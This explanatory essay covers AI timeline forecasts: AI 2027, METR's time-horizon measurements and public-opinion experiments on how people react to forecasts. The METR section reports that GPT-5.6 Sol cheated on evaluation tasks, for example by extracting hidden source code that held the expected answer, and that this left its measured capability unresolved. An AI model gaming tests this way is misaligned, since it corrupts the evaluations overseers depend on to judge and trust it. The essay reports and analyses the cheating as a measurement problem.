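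Kokotajlo wrote a similar story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also worked on *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. One good scenario also can't show that the method is reliable.

The writer of a scenario has to choose one version of every event. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team based the main storyline on what it thought most likely but had to fill in details it considered unlikely. He gives perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would have the goals it has in the story.

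The chance that a whole story is right shrinks quickly as it includes more such choices. If its date has a 25% chance of being right, its account of the government's response 50% and its account of the AI's goals 15%, and the three are independent, all of them will be right about 2% of the time. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true, but readers may judge it more likely because of availability, since the detail makes the story easier to imagine.

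AI 2027's title caused a separate problem, because it refers to the single most likely year, which is often earlier than the median. A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest of the probability later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the probabilities first add up to more than 50%.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates for AGI that the two men have given over the years.

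| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's first two dates are rough conversions from the probabilities he gave for 2040. His median was 2027 when the team began its first draft, but had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. Lifland's median was never as early as 2027. He made his date ten years earlier in 2022, after badly underestimating AI's progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and moved it later in 2025, partly because the group had corrected errors in its model.

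The press presented the later dates as a retreat. The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Inc reported that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his mind. The AI Futures Project complained that several articles implied it had been confident about 2027. Some had also compared its old most likely year with a new median. That comparison would show a two-year delay for the forecaster in the example above even if she had changed none of her probabilities.

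Several newspapers also mistook the default date on the group's forecasting website for Kokotajlo's estimate. The date came from Lifland's estimates, and the page had a note attributing the numbers to him.

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median had moved more than two years later. The group concedes that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently. It has since made Kokotajlo's estimates the website's default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

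### Grading the story

People can check a detailed scenario against events before its main prediction comes due. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on the things it could measure was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario.

That average covers very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. The length of coding task that AI could complete was on schedule compared with a typical run of the group's model, but a third behind compared with the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error.

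The result also depends on the method of averaging. The group averaged its results by category because 7 of its 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%. The group's later estimates were higher than its first, at about 75% in one case and 70% to 90% in another.

The group then used the 65% figure to revise its dates. The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same progress would take about 32 months, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and last until mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation is easy to follow, but it applies one speed to tests, revenue and research, which had moved at different speeds in 2025. The group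 was also assessing its own forecast, although it published a spreadsheet that lets others redo the work.

By November 2026 Kokotajlo was again forecasting an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mother Jones quotes him as writing that it would happen that year "after all" and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". The forecast doesn't belong in the table of AGI dates because it is for an intelligence explosion. But someone who had seen only the headlines about a delay would have thought his latest change was to a later date, when it was to an earlier one.

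Mother Jones also quotes Paul Christiano, who had argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be gradual. He now saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. "Reasonable" could mean 5% to one reader and 40% to another. The magazine at least told its readers that this view was an outlier even among people worried about AI, context of the sort that earlier articles about *AI 2027* needed.

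The most influential new evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR disclosed this and warned that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. For now, outsiders have to take much of this finding on trust, unlike the forecasts in *AI 2027*, which they can grade line by line.

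### One line on a chart

METR's graph of time horizons has become the most familiar chart of past progress in the debate about timelines. Charting past progress doesn't require inventing a company or choosing a year. METR keeps the current version of the graph on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and many readers extend the line into the future themselves.

METR had to correct the graph in March 2026. For each model, it estimates the chance of success on a task as

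p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The slope has a large effect on the 80% horizon. If h is 12 hours, a β of 1 gives an 80% horizon of three hours, while a β of 0.5 gives only 45 minutes.

METR (2026) explained that its program had mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. The strongest models succeed at most of METR's tasks, so METR has little data on where they start to fail, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This is a small change on a graph of this kind, because if the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% cut moves a model back along the trend by about six weeks.

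Other defensible choices change the estimate more. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the estimate fell to about 7 hours when METR's analyst left out the publicly available tasks. In another check, he counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. The estimate fell to 9 hours, even though this change could only improve the model's record, because the curve no longer had to be shallow to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks. The suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the analyst considers the choice of tasks a greater source of uncertainty than any of the statistics.

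A few months later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's place on the graph depended on how it counted cheating, a problem that statistics couldn't solve. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. If METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours. If it left those attempts out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400. If it counted them as successes, the horizon was over 270 hours.

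There are arguments for each choice. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, and leaving out these attempts removes some of the longest and most informative tasks. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

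Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explained this to readers by comparing it to bathroom scales. If the scales show 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots, you have reason to doubt the scales. The comparison roughly preserves the proportions and makes the reason for doubt clear without mentioning confidence intervals.

In a note for METR (2026), one of the original time horizon paper's main authors had already listed the ways people misread it. He warns that the horizon is not how long an AI can work by itself, and that it varies widely between kinds of work. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and one Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Some work is also worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

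He stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, which would bring month-long tasks within reach in 2030. But he warns against reading much into horizons of months or years, because most projects of that length involve working with other people, and none of METR's tasks do. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting faster. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing this assumption can move the date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

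In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with figures from inside two companies. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's measure are 41 and 33 times as long. Some gap is to be expected, because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers and a specialist might be up to ten times faster, but Naam's gap is larger than that. If task length doubles every four months, even a hundredfold gap could close in a little over two years, so his more important claim is that the gap is widening.

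OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) weakens Naam's September claim that results on real research tasks are flat. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Both findings can be true, since success on long tasks can double while the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grows slowly. Success also depended on the kind of work, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, and a single task length doesn't capture that difference well.

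METR has started to measure more of what its time horizon graph leaves out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the graph on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the new AI tests that models designed useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's headline included both the continuing gains and the weak judgement, so even people who read only the headline learned that the graph doesn't cover everything.

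### The same people, nine months later

A panel reduces the influence of any one forecaster. If it answers the same question more than once, researchers can also see whether a change in the results comes from changed opinions or from different people taking part. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, repeated LEAP's question about the size of AI's effects by 2040.

Panelists divide their probability across the whole scale instead of choosing one answer. In 2026 the experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would matter as much as electricity, a 24% chance that it would matter as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans, which left 30% for anything smaller. An article reporting that experts expect AI to be "the next electricity" would be describing the outcome they thought most likely, but they gave it less than a 50% chance.

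Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% moved by no more than one point on the ten-point scale, 15% moved up by more than a point, and 11% moved down by more than a point. The averages rose slightly, but a newspaper that interviewed only someone from the last group, who had become markedly less impressed by AI's prospects, could have reported the opposite trend.

Members of a panel can all make the same mistake, and a wide range doesn't guarantee calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 25% chance happen about a quarter of the time, and checking this takes many settled questions. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, and nobody will be able to score that answer for years. The panel's short-term questions offer a partial check, though people who predict next year's benchmark scores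 well may not do as well at predicting the 2040s.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives the broadest range of all, from a plateau in AI's abilities to rapid acceleration. Its many contributors disagree about what will happen, and a narrower forecast would have hidden that. A government that takes the range seriously will plan for more than one future. But an official who can fund only one new programme can't tell from the range whether to spend the money on a twenty-year retraining scheme for workers or on emergency powers for next year. Almost any outcome would also fit the range, so nobody could grade the forecast the way the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*.

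### A date that sticks or a range that nobody reads

Critics of vivid scenarios worry that readers will remember the date and forget the uncertainty. The press coverage of *AI 2027* is a good example. *AI 2027* states several times that its forecast is uncertain, but newspapers still treated 2027 as a confident prediction. The scenario's defenders can answer that people did at least read it. Mother Jones calls it "viral", and a table of percentiles would be unlikely to spread as widely.

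Neither point settles the matter, because a careless headline can misrepresent a range too. An editor can shorten LEAP's forecast to "AGI by 2050" as easily as a scenario to its title. The problems with *AI 2027* also came less from its level of detail than from putting one year in the title and using the most likely year where readers expected a median. The same scenario could have had a title without a year and given probabilities for several dates on its first page.

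Publishing several scenarios with different dates would also make readers less likely to settle on any one of them, and the AI Futures Project offered prizes for rival scenarios. An easier remedy is the list of past medians that the group published after the newspapers' mistakes. A reader who sees that the same man has given 2070, 2050, 2029, 2027 and 2030 has good reason to expect the next date to change too.

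## Whether hearing a forecast changes minds

Probabilities, old medians and corrected graphs help the public only if people change their expectations when they hear a forecast. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang, who ran the 2018 survey of public timelines with Allan Dafoe, tested this in a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults. Their article on the experiment is in *The Journal of Politics*, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) includes the abstract.

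Menon and Zhang randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups read a forecast, attributed to experts, that progress in robotics and machine learning could let machines do the work of nurses, teachers, legal clerks, software engineers and many others. The forecast said this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group read no date.

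According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), participants then estimated when automation would reach their own jobs and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including limits on automation and more money for AI research.

A nearer date generally did not make people more concerned about job loss, and it did not increase support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about unemployment caused by technology than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences. Participants' estimates of when automation would come moved slightly earlier at most. The university's summary gives no result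 for confidence.

### Two years away or thirty-six

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. It holds that people imagine near events in concrete detail and distant ones in abstract terms. An event can be distant because it is far away in time or space, happens to strangers, or seems unlikely. An accountant who reads that AI will replace her in 2060 may think about "technological change", while one who reads that it will happen in two years may think about her mortgage. If concrete thoughts are more alarming, the 2026 text should have caused the most worry and the 2060 text the least.

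The results did not follow that order. The theory's prediction about policies is less clear, because the theory also implies that people pay more attention to practical difficulties when an event is near. A reader who expects mass unemployment in two years might doubt that any government could set up a basic income in time.

According to UC Merced's summary, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, yet only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. These statements seem to conflict, but they are consistent if "slightly more anxious" means slightly more than the control group, by too little to be significant. They would conflict if it meant that nearer dates caused more worry than distant ones, but the abstract contradicts that reading. So does ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, which reports that the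 2060 text caused more worry than the 2026 one.

These accounts give no effect sizes, but a made-up example shows how the findings could all be true. It has four groups of 610 people each and measures worry in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers typically vary.

| Text | Rise in worry over the control group | Smallest rise that would be significant |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
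| 2030 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 2060 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| All three pooled | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In this example, only the 2060 text has a significant effect by itself. The pooled effect is also significant, because an average over 1,830 readers is more precise than one over 610. But the 2060 group is only 0.05 standard deviations above the 2026 group, far too small a difference to tell the two groups apart. A significant result for 2060 alone therefore doesn't show that distant dates worry people more than near ones.

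According to ScienceBlog, the question was about losing a job within the next decade, which makes the 2060 result stranger. A respondent who took the text literally had no new reason to fear for her job before 2034. She may have reasoned that if AI could do most work by 2060, it would gradually take over some jobs long before then. Or she may have reacted to the idea of machines replacing nurses and teachers and paid little attention to the year.

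### What an experiment of this size can miss

A simple comparison of two groups of 610 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.16 standard deviations, which is 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. Bingaman and colleagues found a difference of roughly this size in support for AI between readers of a hopeful sentence and readers of an alarming one. If the true difference is half as large, the chance of detecting it falls to about 29%.

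If a result wasn't significant, the measured difference was smaller than about 0.11 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.11 on either side of that difference, so it can't go beyond about 0.22, which is 11 percentage points on the evenly split question. Menon and Zhang's results are therefore strong evidence against an effect larger than that, but they can't rule out an effect of 4 points, which could decide a close referendum.

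*AI labor politics* cites the experiment as part of its evidence that AI, like industrial robots before it, does not provoke a "rage against the machine". The experiment can't establish this, because Menon and Zhang measured how people respond to reading about job losses, and people who actually lose their jobs may respond very differently.

### A date too near to believe

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible than claims of imminent disruption, which would explain why the nearest date had so little effect. Their suggestion also fits later evidence from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose public panel expected slower progress on software tasks than its experts did.

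The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey found that the median American expected AGI within two years. If Menon and Zhang's participants thought the same, a forecast of 2026 would have seemed late to many of them. They could still have doubted that employers would replace teachers and nurses so quickly. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how the credibility of expert forecasts affects people's responses, so it is only a guess that participants disbelieved the forecasts.

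The forecasts did not change what people wanted the government to do. Disbelief can't explain this either. The 2060 text made people more worried, so they presumably took it seriously. Many people already have political reasons to support or oppose a basic income, and a forecast about AI doesn't address those reasons.

People who ignored the 2026 date may have been reasonable to do so. *AI labor politics*, written after the experiment, notes that there was still no systematic evidence of widespread job loss. If the text had persuaded everyone, their expectations of job losses would have been less accurate.

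### 14% of jobs or 47%

Menon told the university that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". His experiment compared groups, so it couldn't show whether any individual had changed their mind. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, surveyed the same people before and after giving them an expert estimate.

In May and June 2024, Aoki and colleagues surveyed full-time employees aged 20 to 59 in the United States and Japan, mostly in office and technical jobs. Participants estimated what share of jobs generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. Some then read that a well-known study put the share at 14%, and others read that it was 47%. Neither statement gave a date, so participants had to decide for themselves when this would happen. The original research had estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, but Aoki and colleagues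 changed "exposed" to "replaced" to make the claim easier to understand, which also made it more alarming.

The lower half of the table compares two people who gave the same first estimate and then read different figures, one 14% and the other 47%. The predicted gap between their final estimates is this 33-point difference multiplied by the effects that Aoki and colleagues measured.

| | Japan | United States |
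|---|---|---|
| Left their one-year estimate unchanged | about 70% | about 55% |
| Left their ten-year estimate unchanged | 59% | 46% |
| Resulting gap between one-year estimates | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Resulting gap between ten-year estimates | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |

(In their text, Aoki and colleagues describe the effects as a hundred times larger, but the figures in their regression results are the ones used here.)

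Expert figures can change people's beliefs, but these figures changed them very little. About a fifth of the Americans moved their one-year estimate away from the expert figure. The survey design may explain part of this stability, since people who have just typed "30%" may repeat it to seem consistent.

Confidence explains some of the difference in how much people changed their estimates. Americans who were unsure of their ten-year estimates moved them by 0.15 points for each extra point of difference from the expert figure, compared with 0.05 points for confident Americans. This is sensible, because people who know little about a subject have more to learn from an expert. In Japan, confidence made a clear difference only to the five-year estimates. Americans who used generative AI privately, worked in engineering or had high incomes also changed their estimates less.

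People can change their beliefs about AI without changing what they plan to do. Japanese participants who raised their estimates became more willing to use generative AI at work. Americans who raised theirs expected weaker short-term demand for their own jobs, but became no more willing to learn about the technology or use it.

Two other studies suggest that prior knowledge affects whether people change their minds, though not always in the same direction. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with a background in machine learning read a short text about AI risk, and none of the texts changed their beliefs significantly. But tax firms in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) changed their estimates after receiving figures on how much of particular tax jobs machines could do, while firms without this information hardly changed theirs. Some firms that received figures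 for tax advisers and auditors also raised their estimates for tax clerks, applying what they had learned to related work. A manager may find a figure about her own staff's tasks more useful than a national forecast.

Stubborn beliefs are harder to reconcile with the earlier surveys, which suggested that many people have no fixed timeline and make up a date when a pollster asks. Such people should be easy to influence. But if their answers vary widely at random, that variation could hide a small effect of hearing a forecast. They may also have firm opinions about work, technology and government but not about dates.

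### More than a paragraph

A short text may be too weak to change someone's view of the future. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes one way to check. Besides the texts they mainly wanted to study, the researchers gave some participants a packet of articles about severe AI risks to see whether a single reading session could change anyone's views at all.

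Evidence from longer events is encouraging but less reliable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard book event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The change was smaller among people who already knew more about the subject. However, the attendees had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. With a starting median of 50%, they were also very different from the general public.

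*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments on other subjects that help explain why a nearer date might fail to change minds. The researchers built a program that uses AI to help people write a story about their own lives under some future event. In one experiment, people spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to training grants. In the other, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily lives. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject.

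Compared with reading, writing made the problem feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. But support for policies to address it rose by 0.54 for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. They also measured policy support with different questions for the two topics, which may explain some of the difference.

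A forecast with a near date can change support for policies in this way only if it first makes the event feel close. Menon and Zhang's texts may not have done so, because a nurse who reads "2026" learns when something might happen but not how it would affect her ward. Even if the date had made job losses feel closer, her views on a basic income might have changed as little as most people's views on science funding.

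Researchers can also give people an AI system to use instead of a text to read. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment that did this with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Using generative AI improved participants' attitudes to the technology and did not make them feel that their jobs were at greater risk, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Menon and Zhang found that concern rose but policy preferences did not change, so worry and support for government help don't have to rise together.

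Demonstrations can also mislead people about timelines. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) used mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do well on problems that were easy for people and badly on hard ones, and seeing many of its results did not fully correct this. People might therefore assume that AI can already do a bookkeeper's job if they watch it solve an olympiad problem, or that advanced AI is decades away if they see it fail at simple arithmetic.

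Information about automation can also reassure people. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) found that most Americans and Germans surveyed saw digital technology as a major threat to employment. Giving them scientific findings about its likely effects on jobs reduced their concern, though the response depended on their prior beliefs. The paper's first version came out in July 2022, before ChatGPT, so the same information might be less reassuring now.

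### Experiments around the events of 2026

Menon and Zhang's participants answered more than two years before the July break-ins and the September warnings. Most of the newer experiments also came too early to show whether people now respond differently to forecasts with near dates. In March, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) published a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy on why AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, an experiment that gives people information about the automation risk to their own jobs, was on the programme of an April conference.

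In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to survey 1,500 people between 16 and 27 June. One group would watch a video about technology replacing workers, another a video about technology making workers more productive, and a control group a video about an unrelated economic theorem. The videos cover what technology does to jobs, not how soon. The survey was due to end less than three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers, so its results could still serve as a baseline if the researchers repeated the experiment.

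Anyone who repeats Menon and Zhang's experiment now will need a new near date, since 2026 is no longer two years away. Fossett (*Anticipating AI*, 2026) registered an experiment on beliefs about technological progress and decisions about what to learn. It was due to run from July 2025 until 30 September 2026, so some participants may have answered after the break-ins and the warnings. Fossett's team is keeping the design secret until the study is complete so that participants don't learn what it tests.
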